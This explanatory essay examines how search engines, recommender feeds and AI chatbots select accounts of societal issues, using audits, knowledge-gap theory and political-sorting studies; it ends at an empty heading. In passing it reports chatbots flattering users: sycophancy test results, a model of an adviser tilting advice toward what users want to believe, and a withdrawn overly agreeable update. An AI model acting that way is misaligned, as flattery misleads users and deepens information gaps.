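# How AI search engines and chatbots select accounts of societal issues, and the information inequality that can follow

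## How a question becomes an answer: ranking, retrieval and generated text

Search engines, social media feeds and AI chatbots select much of what people read about public issues. A search engine ranks links to web pages. A feed recommends posts and articles that its user didn't ask for. A chatbot writes its own reply using a large language model, which is software trained on an enormous amount of text to generate more text. The big chatbots can now search the web and write one answer from the pages they find. This is called generative search, and it includes ChatGPT with search and the AI summaries that appear among the links on results pages, such as Google's AI Overviews.

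All of these systems have to leave out nearly everything written on a subject. But if some groups keep getting less accurate, less complete or narrower information than others, the result is *information inequality*, and this selection may be part of the cause.

A two-hundred-word answer to the question "How have the tariffs affected the country?" can cover only some of the effects and the disputes about them. A tariff is a tax on imports. It brings in revenue, raises some prices, protects some jobs and endangers others, and may provoke other countries to retaliate. Economists argue about the size of each effect, and politicians argue about which effects matter.

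In an invented example, the tariffs raised $10 billion in a year, steelmakers hired 4,000 people, and the average household paid $200 more for its shopping. One answer might read, "The tariffs have brought in $10 billion and helped steelmakers take on 4,000 workers, although some prices have gone up." Another might read, "The tariffs cost the average household $200 last year. Steelmakers added 4,000 jobs." Both answers are accurate, but someone who reads only the first will probably think the policy worked at a modest price, while someone who reads only the second will think families are paying for a few thousand jobs.

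That is *framing*: presenting an issue so that some causes, facts or values stand out and others recede. *Slant* is a measurable lean, in an answer or a set of sources, towards one political side. To get from framing to slant, somebody has to establish which side prefers which emphasis and then count. One answer that opens with household costs is weak evidence of anything. A thousand answers that nearly all open with household costs, in a country where the opposition campaigns on them, do have a slant. (Whether the slant is unfair is a further question, since the evidence may itself favour one side.)

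### A search engine ranks links

Selection starts with the user's wording. Someone who types "tariffs cost to families" is asking for different pages than someone who types "jobs saved by tariffs". The engine then looks in its index, the stored collection of pages it has already visited, and cannot show a page that is missing from it. Google's index holds hundreds of billions of pages and other items, so most of the selection happens when the engine ranks them.

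Google's *How results are automatically generated* lists the factors that determine that order: the meaning of the query, the page's relevance to it, signs of quality (such as links from other prominent websites), how well the page works on the user's device, and the user's location and settings. The weight of each factor depends on the query, and freshness counts for more when the subject is in the news. On the morning after a tariff announcement, for example, the top links will probably be about the announcement, with a careful study of last year's prices ranked below them.

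Google also states there that it did not design these systems to analyse a page's viewpoint or political leaning. The top results can still lean one way politically if a country's prominent, much-linked news sites do.

*Personalisation* means changing results or answers according to what the system knows or infers about the user. By Google's own account, it plays a fairly small part in ordinary search. Google's *How Search works with your activity* says that, for most searches, people who type the same words from the same place get the same results. According to Google's help pages, results can still differ with the time of the search, the data centre that handles it, the language, the type of device and the user's recent searches. Signed-in users who get personalised results can click a link to see the list without personalisation, an option most feeds and chatbots don't offer.

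### A feed recommends posts

A social media feed chooses which posts to show without the user asking a question. Someone scrolling may or may not see a post about tariffs, and has no list of the posts the feed left out.

*How Platform Recommenders Work* (2022), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, describes the typical feed as a pipeline that starts with every item on the platform. Moderation removes items in forbidden categories, and a fast filter called candidate generation then narrows the rest to those the user might plausibly want. *Recommended Selves* (2026), a paper on authenticity and algorithmic filtering, estimates that about 500 items remain out of potentially millions. A ranking model scores them, mainly by how likely the user is to engage with each one, and a last step often reorders them for secondary goals.

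Engagement usually means some mixture of likes, shares, comments, views and dwell time (how long a person lingers on a post), with a bonus for newer posts, as *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) summarises the practice of the large platforms. The social network X has published code for its version; the trade publication PPC Land dates the release to 20 January 2026. X's documentation describes two supplies of posts, one from accounts the user follows and one from everyone else, and a model that predicts the probability of each kind of engagement. The final score is a weighted combination:

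score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

The weights strongly affect the ranking. In a hypothetical example, a calm post about tariff revenue has a 6% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply, while an angry post about prices has a 3% chance of each. If likes and replies count equally, the calm post ranks higher, by 7 to 6. If a reply counts five times as much as a like, the angry post ranks higher, by 18 to 11. Every platform that ranks this way has to choose weights, and companies tune their feeds for long sessions, engagement and return visits because they sell the attention to advertisers, according to an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. Platforms typically also estimate whether an item is clickbait or low-quality news, so they can rank it lower.

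A feed selects stories mainly through personalisation, using the user's past behaviour where a search engine uses a query. Two people can therefore see quite different stories about tariffs even if neither has expressed an opinion about them.

### A chatbot searches, reads and writes

A chatbot may answer without searching, in which case it relies on training text that ends at some date before the user's question. When it does search, it rarely uses the question as typed. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT* explains that ChatGPT typically rewrites the question as one or more targeted queries and may send more after processing the first results. Google calls its own version "query fan-out" in a guide for website owners, where the example is a question about a weedy lawn that might lead to separate searches for herbicides and for ways to remove weeds without chemicals. The tariff question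 could become "tariff revenue this year" or "tariffs grocery prices", and that choice would set much of the answer's framing before the system retrieved any pages.

For *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded the data that ChatGPT's servers stream to the browser during an answer, including the rewritten queries and the pages that come back. Between March and July 2026 they asked ChatGPT 80 questions, half in English and half in Chinese, 20 times each under two fast settings, GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant. In the runs where they could see the queries, neither setting searched for the user's exact words. For the Chinese questions, about two thirds of the runs searched only in English.

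The study also included a smaller sample from GPT-5.4 Thinking, a slower setting that reasons before it replies. It issued nearly 12 queries per answer, over about three rounds of searching, while the fast settings usually issued one or two. More than half of its later queries used the "site:" command, which restricts a search to one website. In those cases, the model had chosen the source before seeing what other sites offered.

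Companies' models also differ in what they search for. In *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models the same simple question about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from 17 October to 3 November 2026. Anthropic's Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in 6%. OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini rarely searched for polls and looked for the candidates' positions instead. A voter's choice of chatbot was therefore likely to affect whether the answer focused on who was ahead or on policy.

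The searches return candidate pages, and the system keeps a few of them. A website can be excluded earlier, because OpenAI requires sites to admit its crawler (the program that visits and copies pages) and Google requires a page to be in its ordinary index. In the recordings by Jiang and colleagues, the two fast settings retrieved about 19 and 23 main candidates per answer and cited about six; the slower one retrieved about 74 and cited eight. A high position in the results helped a page only somewhat, since the fast settings still cited roughly a fifth of the candidates below fifteenth place. Pages with long extracts were cited more often. About 17% of the cited extracts ran to 500 characters or more, against under 2% of the rest. Perhaps a long extract gives the model more complete material to work from, but length may also reflect the type of source, and these two explanations can't be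 separated using the recordings.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) reports an experiment that isolates the model's effect on which search results are cited. Six models received the same ten search results for each of five questions about the 2026 US midterm elections. The three Claude models cited between 6.4 and 7.3 of the ten on average, and the three GPT models between 2.6 and 3.1. On average, a reader of a GPT answer therefore got fewer than half as many links as a reader of a Claude answer.

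A search engine lists its results with the names of the outlets and leaves the reader to choose among them. A chatbot instead writes an answer from what it retrieves, which means it selects which points to include, which to put first, and how to word them, such as whether tariffs "cost" households money or "brought in" revenue. Citations help readers check the answer, but they don't show what the system retrieved and left out. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) defines a citation as a link that the platform itself identifies as a source for the response, so a cited page is one the system credits but may not have used.

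*Memory*, a feature that carries information from earlier conversations into later answers, can affect several of these steps at once. In OpenAI's example, a user in San Francisco who has mentioned being vegan asks for nearby restaurants, and ChatGPT may search for vegan ones. Similarly, someone who once mentioned running an import business might ask about tariffs and get an answer about importers' costs. Google lets users of AI Mode, its conversational search, connect their Gmail and photo library so that answers can draw on past purchases and interests. Few people would object to this when looking for a restaurant, but on a contested issue, a user may not know that the search engine received a different query from the one sent for a neighbour who asked the same thing.

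### Error, slant, narrow range and unequal treatment

Complaints about AI answers often run together four things that need separate evidence.

A chatbot that puts tariff revenue at $100 billion when the true figure is $10 billion has made a factual error, which may not favour any side. Answers are slanted if they consistently dwell on what one party likes to talk about, even if every figure is right. A chatbot can be accurate and politically even but still have a narrow range of sources, if it builds every answer from the same three national news agencies and never includes the views of farmers, trade unions or foreign exporters. Unequal treatment is a difference between the answers that users get, such as a full answer in English and a thin one in Vietnamese, or an emphasis on jobs for Republicans and on prices for Democrats.

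The size of a system's slant and how much that slant varies between users affect inequality differently. A heavy slant that is the same for everyone creates no gap between the system's own users, although it may create one between them and people who use something else. A system that looks balanced on average may still lean left for half its users and right for the other half, which creates a gap that the average doesn't show.

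A chatbot that links to sources more often than another can still be less accurate. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), GPT-5 cited at least one web page in 97.8% of its responses and got 85.0% of the answers right, while Gemini 3 Pro cited a page in 84.7% and got 93.7% right.

### How an audit works

An *audit* sends questions to a system, changing one thing while keeping everything else the same, and compares the outputs. Auditors often change the simulated user, an invented profile or scripted account that stands in for a real person.

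In some runs of Hagar's experiment, the model received a one-sentence memory, such as that the user identifies as a Republican. In others it received none. A placebo memory, that the user keeps a houseplant on their desk, tested whether having any memory at all had an effect. Hagar ran each combination of model, memory and question ten times in early October 2026, for a total of 3,000 trials. Each trial with a memory was matched with one without, in which the model received the search results in the same order.

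Hagar measured each answer's slant from the first three articles it cited. The score is the number of articles from right-leaning publishers minus the number from left-leaning ones, divided by the total number of articles, so it runs from −1 (all left) to +1 (all right). Without any memory, the six models' average scores ranged from −0.10 to −0.36. The Republican memory moved the average 0.125 to the right, about the same as replacing one left-leaning article with a right-leaning one in one of every five answers. The houseplant memory had no detectable effect. One weakness of the measure is that it rates publishers, not articles, so a neutral report in a conservative newspaper counts as right-leaning.

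The same question gets a different answer each time because language models choose their words partly by chance and search results shift, so auditors repeat questions to measure how much the answers vary. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 health questions from real patients to GPT-5.4 three times each in April 2026, with nothing changed. They compared the cited pages by Jaccard overlap, which is the number of pages two answers share divided by the total number of different pages they cite. For example, two answers that cite six pages each and share one cite 11 different pages, so their overlap is 1/11, or 9%. Repeated answers overlapped by only 17–18% for pages and 39% for websites.

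That figure is a *noise baseline*, a measure of how much answers vary when the same question is repeated with nothing changed. If an auditor asked about tariffs once as a Republican and once as a Democrat, and the two answers had under a fifth of their pages in common, the difference might be due to chance alone. The baseline also makes it less striking that most pairs of models in Miyazaki and Thompson's study shared less than 10% of their sources on the same question and day. If health questions are any guide, two answers from the same model might share less than 20%.

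Answers that draw on different pages can still give similar accounts. In the same GPT-5.4 answers, Pu and colleagues compared the clinical ideas that each response added to the patient's question, such as possible diagnoses and tests. These ideas overlapped by about 62% across repeated answers to the same question. The overlap may be lower for politics, because medical websites presumably agree with one another more than newspapers do about tariffs.

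After establishing a baseline, the auditor tests whether the changed condition produces a larger difference than repetition alone would. Hagar randomly swapped the "memory" and "no memory" labels within each pair of twins, recalculated the average shift, and repeated this 100,000 times to see how often chance produced a shift as large as the one observed.

Audits and experiments use many different scales, so researchers often convert a difference into standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread around their average, and the *standardised effect size* is

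d = (average of group A − average of group B) / standard deviation

A researcher might score answers from 0 to 100 for how favourable they are to tariffs. If group A's answers average 54, group B's average 50, and the standard deviation is 20, then d is 4/20, or 0.2. If the scores follow a bell curve, an answer drawn at random from group A will be more favourable than one drawn from group B about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the two averages were equal. If the averages differed by a full standard deviation, it would be 76%.

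A standardized effect is a difference divided by a standard deviation. If a model's answers have a standard deviation of only 4, the same four-point difference becomes an effect of 1.0, although readers would notice nothing new. The size of a 0.2 effect on people's opinions therefore can't be usefully compared with that of a 0.2 effect on a chatbot's answers, because the first is relative to the spread among people and the second to the spread among answers.

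### The developer interface and the consumer product

Many audits test a model through its developer interface, or API (application programming interface), rather than through the product that people use. An API lets a program send text to the model and collect the reply. This is cheap and quick, whereas, as *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) points out, studying the chat window is difficult and costly. But the consumer product adds hidden standing instructions known as the system prompt, software that decides which version of the model handles a request, memory, search tools and filters.

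The layers make a difference even without memory and search. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent identical prompts to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through both the developer interface (API) and the consumer chatbots. They ran the tests between March and May 2026 with personalisation and web tools turned off, except that Gemini was instructed not to search. Across nine standard tests, scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average through the API. Some gaps were far larger. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28 points worse in the consumer product on a test of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with what the user appears to believe. Adding publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to the API requests hardly changed the typical gap. The researchers could not confirm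 that both channels served the same version of each model, so version differences may explain part of the gap.

The mismatch between ChatGPT and the API is clearer in their choice of sources. Pu and colleagues found that the pages the two cited for the same question overlapped by 10.9%, clearly below the 17–18% overlap when a question was simply repeated. Jiang and colleagues combined everything the API returned in 20 runs per question with five pages of Google results, and this pool contained only 26–28% of the pages that ChatGPT cited. It contained about half of the websites, so an API audit is a better guide to which outlets appear than to which articles. In one of the comparisons in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), the chat product cited 72% of all the pages that either channel cited, and the API cited 31%. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of shopping advice,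 reports that the kinds of source also differ.

API studies are still useful. Hagar could attribute a shift in citations to one sentence of memory because the test ran in an open setup where every instruction was visible, unlike in ChatGPT's own interface. Such a study can show that a model can respond to a memory in a certain way, but measuring how often real users get that response requires testing the product itself.

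Products also change while people are testing them, often without notice. In two of Jiang and colleagues' sessions, ChatGPT switched to a fallback model after 14 and 16 successful runs, and they advise auditors to check which model produced each response.

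## Why selection might widen or narrow information gaps

A theory of how selection affects information inequality has to cover readers as well as answers. When two groups get identical answers, one can still end up better informed if it asks more often or understands more of what it reads. Groups that get different answers can also end up equally well informed. The main theories make different predictions about whether selection will widen or narrow information gaps.

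### Search engines and small websites

Introna and Nissenbaum argued in *Shaping the web* (2000, reprinted 2007) that search engines systematically excluded some sites and types of site, partly by design and partly by accident, and gave others prominence at their expense. A small group's website could therefore be online but have almost no readers, even though many scholars in 2000 still hoped the web would let anyone be heard.

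Introna and Nissenbaum also doubted that competition would fix this. According to Granka (2010), in *The Politics of Search*, they expected the market to pander to mass tastes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 people who search for "tariffs" want to know about prices, and the other five are beekeepers worried about imported honey. An engine designed to please as many people as possible will fill its first page with stories about prices, and so will its rivals. Granka reports that Introna and Nissenbaum wanted public oversight of search engines and disclosure of the ranking rules.

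Granka, who worked at Google as well as Stanford, replied that full disclosure would mostly help spammers. If every engine used the same published formula, searchers would also get the same sites everywhere. Granka likened clicks to votes, because an engine may move the third result up when people click it more than the two above it. But this comparison rather supports the original complaint, since the beekeepers would always be outvoted.

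### The knowledge gap hypothesis

In *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*, Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970) hypothesized that as more mass-media information enters a society, people of higher socioeconomic status pick it up faster, so the gap in knowledge tends to grow even if everyone learns something. They measured status by education. The hypothesis covers public affairs and science, and does not necessarily extend to subjects with their own audiences, such as sport or gardening.

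They gave five reasons. Better-educated people usually read more easily, and they already know enough about a subject to notice and understand news about it. They have more people to discuss the subject with, and they are more likely to seek out such news and remember it. Most serious news also came in print, which was aimed at educated readers and tended to drop a subject once it stopped being new.

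Between 1949 and 1965, the share of college-educated Americans who expected people to reach the moon rose from under 20% to over 80%. Among those with only a grade-school education, it rose to 38%. This fits the knowledge gap hypothesis, although expecting a moon landing is an odd measure of knowledge, and the college-educated group also became younger.

At the end of the first week of a 1959 newspaper strike, a researcher gave an 11-question current-events quiz in the affected community and in a nearby one that still had a newspaper. College-educated people answered an average of 1.08 more questions correctly than high-school-educated people in the community with a newspaper, and 0.44 more in the one without. The strike may have reduced the college-educated group's advantage, but nobody had tested the two communities beforehand, and the one with the newspaper was wealthier.

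In a 1968 experiment in Minneapolis and St. Paul, Tichenor and colleagues also had interviewers ask 600 adults to read two science articles and say what they remembered. Education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had already been heavily publicised. For the second social science article, for example, the correlation was 0.28 for well-publicised topics and 0.12 for the others. For the first article people read, the differences were too small to rule out chance.

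### The levelling argument

Tichenor and colleagues thought television might be a "knowledge leveler" in some areas, because how much people watched depended less on their education. A chatbot seems a better candidate because it can explain a tariff in short sentences to someone who left school at fourteen, then explain it again using the price of a pair of shoes. People with an economist in the family could already get this kind of help, so a cheap chatbot that can explain things repeatedly should do most for people who had nobody to ask.

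Chatbots weaken some of the causes of the knowledge gap. Reading skill matters less when readers can ask for a simpler version, and a chatbot will explain a two-year-old tariff after newspapers have stopped covering it. But readers still have to know that the tariff exists and care enough to ask. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, a sceptical paper on AI and politics, predicts that most people will still consume fairly little political news even if AI use becomes widespread. If so, even excellent explanations may mainly help people who already follow the subject.

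The people who most need good answers may also get worse ones. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, built a mathematical model of an adviser that knows more than the user and aims both to be accurate and to raise the user's perceived welfare. The second aim gives the adviser an incentive to tilt its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Users who expect the tilt can discount it but still learn less, because the advice follows the facts less closely. Users who underestimate the tilt mistake flattery for information.

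In the model, better-informed people get more informative and less slanted advice, presumably because a single message changes their beliefs less. These results follow from the model's assumptions, and its adviser does not represent any particular chatbot. Still, they show how the same product could give less accurate answers to the group that knew less to begin with.

### A worked example

Whether the gap grows depends on quantities that a small invented example can separate. Suppose group A can answer 60 of 100 questions about public affairs and group B can answer 40. Both get a tool that can correct their errors. For now, assume that people believe its correct answers, ignore its wrong ones and keep what they already know. Then

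share of errors corrected = share of those questions they ask about × accuracy of the answers

Group A asks about 60% of the questions it would get wrong, and 90% of the answers it gets are right, so the tool corrects 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of its errors. Group B asks about 30% and gets 70% accuracy, so the tool corrects 21%. The new scores are

A: 60 + (40 × 0.54) = 81.6

B: 40 + (60 × 0.21) = 52.6

Both groups know more than before, but the gap between them has grown from 20 points to 29. If the tool had corrected 40% of each group's errors, the gap would have shrunk to 12 points.

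| Situation | A's score | B's score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| A asks about 60% of its errors, accuracy 90%; B asks about 30%, accuracy 70% | 81.6 | 52.6 | 29 |
| The same, but B also gets 90% accuracy | 81.6 | 56.2 | 25.4 |
| The same as the second row, but B also asks about 60% | 81.6 | 65.2 | 16.4 |
| The tool corrects 40% of both groups' errors | 76 | 64 | 12 |

With these numbers, giving group B equally accurate answers still leaves a wider gap than having no tool. Getting group B to ask as often as group A narrows the gap, even if group B's answers remain less accurate. An audit that measured only accuracy would detect a real unfairness, 90% against 70%, but would miss the difference in how often the groups ask, which is the larger cause of the gap.

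Group B starts with more errors, so it can catch up even if the tool corrects a smaller share of them. The gap narrows as long as the tool corrects B's errors at more than two thirds of the rate for A's. On a subject that hardly anyone knows, both groups start with almost as many errors as each other, so the two rates must be nearly equal. If A starts with 6 correct answers out of 100 and B with 4, the tool must correct B's errors at about 98% of A's rate to keep the gap from growing.

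Wrong answers can also replace right ones. Suppose that, in the unequal case, group A also asks about 60% of the questions it could already answer and group B about 30%, and that both believe whatever the tool tells them. Group A then loses 60 × 0.6 × 0.1 = 3.6 points and group B loses 40 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 3.6, so the gap stays at 29. (Group A knows more and asks more often, but it gets fewer wrong answers.)

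To work out the information gap between groups for a real tool, researchers would need to know what each group knew beforehand, how often its members ask the tool questions, how accurate the answers they get are, and how often they believe the right and the wrong answers. An audit can measure only the accuracy. Researchers would need surveys of use and experiments with readers to measure the rest.

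### The filter bubble

In December 2009 Google began personalising search results for everyone, including people who weren't logged in. Pariser, in *The Filter Bubble* (2011), argued that such systems use past behaviour to guess what each person wants, and create a separate "universe of information" for each of us. People who watch a partisan news channel have chosen it, usually know its leaning and share it with other viewers, whereas each user is alone in a filter bubble, can't see how the filter works and never chose it. In a newspaper essay the same year, Pariser wrote that democracy depends on citizens engaging with more than one viewpoint.

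In the best-known example, Pariser asked two friends to search for "BP" during the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. One got news, including links about the spill. The other got investment information, and the only mention of the spill on the first page was an advertisement from BP.

The two searches by Pariser's friends are very little evidence, especially with no repeat to show how much the results varied by chance. Both friends were educated, left-leaning white women from the Northeast, so politics probably doesn't explain the difference between their results. A reviewer quoted in The Week tried something similar with a handful of people and got almost identical results, and researchers have since run much larger audits of search engines and feeds.

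In the BP case, one person gets the news and another misses it, which creates a gap in knowledge. A political filter bubble need not create such a gap. A left-wing reader and a right-wing reader could each get accurate, fairly complete information with a different emphasis, and know about the same amount. They might still find it hard to argue about tariffs, because each would keep raising facts the other had never come across.

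A chatbot with memory may fit Pariser's description better than an ordinary search engine does, because the conversation is private and few users know what the system searched for.

### Fragmentation and homogenisation

Pariser worried about *fragmentation*, in which groups get different accounts of the same issue. Introna and Nissenbaum worried about something closer to *homogenisation*, in which everyone gets the same account and it leaves out minority views.

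Suppose there are ten sound arguments about a tariff. In a fragmented country, half the public meets arguments one to five and the other half meets six to ten. In a homogenised country, everyone meets one to five. A survey that only counted how many arguments each person knows would give the same result in both countries, because everyone has met five. Yet the fragmented public knows all ten between them, although its two halves have none in common. In the homogenised country, people can all discuss the same five arguments, but nobody can bring up the other five.

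*Human AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models one route to homogenisation. Users need effort to tell an AI exactly what they want, so they trade some accuracy for convenience. For instance, someone who wants an unusual angle on tariffs may accept the standard one to avoid writing a longer prompt. In the model, outputs can become more alike, especially if developers train the AI on AI-generated text, and a bias in the AI may become a societal bias.

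Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, blame the chatbot format, which presents one finished answer in one authoritative voice. They argue that this format reduces cultural and moral diversity, while chatbots' tendency to agree with users strengthens each user's existing beliefs. If they are right, the same product can make users more alike on subjects where they have no opinion and push them apart on subjects where they do. But their paper is a selective review of other people's studies and has no new data on how often either effect occurs. They propose showing several personas with different views side by side.

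A remedy for one of these harms can worsen the other. The political scientist Andrew Hall told Stanford's business school that separate models for different political views might be a good idea, since no company would then seem to dictate values to everyone. But he also asked whether it is good for people to have an AI that only tells them what they already believe. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, warns that politically diverse AI systems could worsen polarisation as users seek out ones that share their views.

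### Political sorting and user feedback

*Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback* (Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues, 2026) describes how separate models could emerge without anyone deciding to build them. Users with different politics choose different chatbots, each company trains its chatbot on feedback from its own users, and the resulting differences influence who chooses which chatbot next.

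Some evidence suggests that people choose chatbots along party lines. In a companion experiment with 1,884 Americans, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when the researchers paid for accurate answers. About 71% went back to a model they had preferred before.

To test the effect of feedback, the researchers trained pairs of identical models on the preferences of synthetic users. One model in each pair learned from an audience that was 90% Democratic and the other from one that was 90% Republican. The researchers chose 500 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys that Democrats and Republicans had answered very differently. The model wrote eight candidate answers to each question, and each of 50 synthetic users preferred the option with the most support in their party and rejected the one with the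 least. The training method, direct preference optimisation, makes preferred answers more likely and rejected ones less likely.

The researchers then asked both copies 160 new questions on which the parties also disagreed, without mentioning the user's politics. Averaged over five training runs, the copies chose different answers on 40.9% of the questions for Qwen2.5-1.5B, 20.6% for GPT-OSS-20B and 12.1% for Mistral-7B. The last number in each name is the model's approximate size in billions of parameters, the values adjusted in training. In every run, the copy with the Democratic audience gave the more Democratic answers on average. If the direction were random, the chance of this happening in all five runs of a given model would be 1 in 32.

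The effect sometimes spread to subjects that the researchers had left out of training. Copies of Qwen still disagreed on 34–40% of questions about those subjects, and the disagreement followed party lines. For Mistral this held mainly on economic policy and welfare, and for GPT-OSS the political direction was inconsistent.

These percentages overstate the political distance between the copies. Some of the disagreement may come from chance in training, which the main experiment could not measure because it had no pair of copies trained on the same mix of users. Many of the differing answers may also be politically close. An answer's score is its support among Democrats minus its support among Republicans, so an option chosen by 50% of Democrats and 20% of Republicans scores 0.30. In a side experiment with a still smaller Qwen model, the copies disagreed on 31.9% of questions, but their average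 scores differed by only 0.057. With lighter training, copies of the main experiment's models disagreed much less, on 3.1% of questions for Qwen and 3.8% for Mistral.

A simulation then combined the choosing and the learning. It had 5,000 users and four chatbots, all with positions on a scale from −1 (left) to +1 (right). After each round, every chatbot moved according to this rule:

new position = old position + 0.05 × (audience's average − old position) − 0.01 × old position

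The last term represents the company pulling its model back towards neutral. In the simulation, the two political groups centre on −0.4 (left) and +0.4 (right), so an audience that is 90% right-leaning averages +0.32. Its chatbot would settle at about +0.27 if the audience stayed the same, but a chatbot that moves right attracts more right-leaning users. In the main simulation, small initial differences between chatbots grew, and chatbots that began slightly to one side usually stayed on that side. The differences did not grow when users cared less about political fit or when companies pulled harder towards neutral.

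Real audiences are probably much less lopsided than 90 to 10. The largest partisan gap in choices that the study takes from the companion experiment was 19.9 percentage points. With two equally popular chatbots and equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, a gap that size would split each chatbot's audience about 60 to 40. Such an audience averages 0.08 on the simulation's scale, a quarter of the pull in the training experiment.

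The trained models also differ greatly from the products people use. They are small, and they answered survey questions about opinions rather than searching for pages or writing accounts of issues. Companies can balance feedback before using it, and they disclose little about how they do so. Törnberg and colleagues present their work as a test of a mechanism and do not estimate its strength in deployed chatbots. They also did not test whether people would notice the differences between the trained copies and choose accordingly.

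Deployed chatbots change over time, and feedback seems to be one of the causes. The essay *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* recounts how OpenAI withdrew an overly agreeable update and promised to rely less on short-term feedback. That update drifted towards agreeing with everyone rather than towards one party. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) reports that six deployed systems behave very differently on contested topics and that their behaviour changes between versions. These differences could come from decisions inside the companies rather than from feedback.

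If feedback did start to make chatbots diverge, companies could pool that feedback. In the side experiment with the smallest Qwen model, replacing half of each copy's feedback with feedback from the general population cut disagreement from 31.9% to 16.9%, and replacing all of it cut disagreement to 3.8%. Each figure comes from one run.

One shared chatbot could still tell people different things. In another exploratory test, the researchers trained each model on balanced feedback that named the user's party. Mistral then gave Democrats and Republicans different answers to 19–24% of new questions, while Qwen did so on only 3–4%. If a pooled chatbot did give everyone the same answer, somebody would have to decide whose preferences it followed. Averaging preferences over the whole population would give the beekeepers about as much weight as they had when the search engine counted clicks.

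## Audits of ranked search results and recommender feeds

Ranked lists are easier to audit than written answers because an auditor can save a page of links and count what it contains, but deciding what the counts should have been is much harder.

### Search results before two elections

Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, counted the parties, politicians and issues that came up in searches before two elections in 2024. In the week before the European Parliament election of 9 June, 25 bots in Austria, Germany, Ireland, Poland and Portugal typed the same queries into Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and Yahoo. Before the US presidential election of 5 November, other bots did so from 15 counties, some Republican and some Democratic. Each bot was an automated browser that typed and scrolled at a human pace and connected through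 a home internet address. The queries, such as "european parliament parties" and "who should I vote for US elections 2024", named no party or politician.

The bots saved 4,358 first pages, with about eight results on each. GPT-4o picked out the names of parties, politicians and political groups in the headlines and web addresses, and people checked its work. Many results contained no such names, because they led to general sites such as the EU's own. The share that did ranged from 7% on Bing in Europe to 59% on Google in the US.

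Among the European results that named someone, the radical right appeared more often than any other political family on all four engines. On Yahoo and DuckDuckGo, it appeared more often than all the others combined. The pattern held even in Ireland and Portugal, where radical-right parties were weak. The exceptions were Google's results in Germany and Austria.

The researchers did not score tone, so a headline calling a party dangerous counts the same as one praising it, and some of these mentions are surely hostile. They argue that visibility influences votes whatever the tone, but a high count of mentions is not the same as a slant in a party's favour.

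In the US, all four engines named Democrats and Republicans about equally often, with a small but consistent tilt towards Republicans. Searching from a Republican or a Democratic county made no notable difference. The engines differed more when queries asked for the most important issues of the election. The researchers used voter surveys to classify the issues in the results by which party's voters cared about them more. On Google, 83% of the issues were ones Republicans cared about more, while the other three engines were fairly balanced.

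Much of that 83% comes from results about the economy, which was classed as a Republican issue although voters of both parties care about it. Without the economy, the figure was 62%, so Google's results still leaned towards Republican issues. If the 62% is a share of the remaining results, the economy made up about 55% of the original ones.

The chatbot sample was far smaller, at 205 answers from Copilot and ChatGPT (128 about the European election and 77 about the American one). ChatGPT also named the radical right most often in Europe, and both chatbots gave Green parties more attention than most comparisons would predict. On American issues, ChatGPT matched voters' stated priorities more closely than Google did. Both chatbots refused some questions, and the refusal rates varied by country. There were only about 25 European answers per country, split between the two chatbots, which is too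 few to support strong conclusions about any one country. Some of ChatGPT's answers also came through the developer interface.

### What should the counts match?

To call a party overrepresented, an auditor needs a baseline, the share of mentions that a neutral engine would give it. Different baselines can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a party in a country with five political families won 10% of the vote in the last election, stands at 18% in the polls and gets 30% of the news coverage. If it gets 25% of the mentions in search results, it is overrepresented relative to its vote share and polling but underrepresented relative to its news coverage.

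| Baseline | The party's share | Search results compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| Last election | 10% | 15 points over |
| Current polls | 18% | 7 points over |
| Equal shares for all five families | 20% | 5 points over |
| News coverage | 30% | 5 points under |

An auditor could use the same pages to accuse the engine of promoting the party or of hiding it.

Each baseline has a flaw. Past votes favour established parties. Polls are more current, but a new party will struggle to rise in them if voters don't hear about it. Equal shares would give a party with almost no supporters as much space as the governing party, although a voter who wants to know all the options might prefer that.

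News coverage is probably the fairest baseline for judging the engine itself, since an engine can only rank what people have published. But this baseline misses any slant in the coverage. If newspapers write too much about a party and the engine reproduces their proportions, an audit will show no bias even though readers see too much of that party. That limitation is acceptable when studying the engine, but the other baselines matter more when studying what the public learns.

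The European result for Google is stronger than most because it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline. The radical right's share of Google's mentions exceeded its share of the 2019 vote by 32 percentage points, its standing in the polls by 30 and its share of news coverage by 17, and it also exceeded an equal share. Subtracting the 17 from the 30 suggests that news coverage already contained about 13 of the points by which Google exceeded the polls, and that the other 17 arose somewhere between the news and the results page. The result for ChatGPT does depend on the baseline, because the radical right's share of mentions exceeded its vote and poll shares but not its share of news coverage.

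Damião and colleagues could not establish the cause. Radical-right parties may rank higher because more people search for them or click on pages about them, but people may also search and click more because the engines keep showing them those parties. The parties could also be better at getting their pages ranked.

### How the wording of a query changes the results

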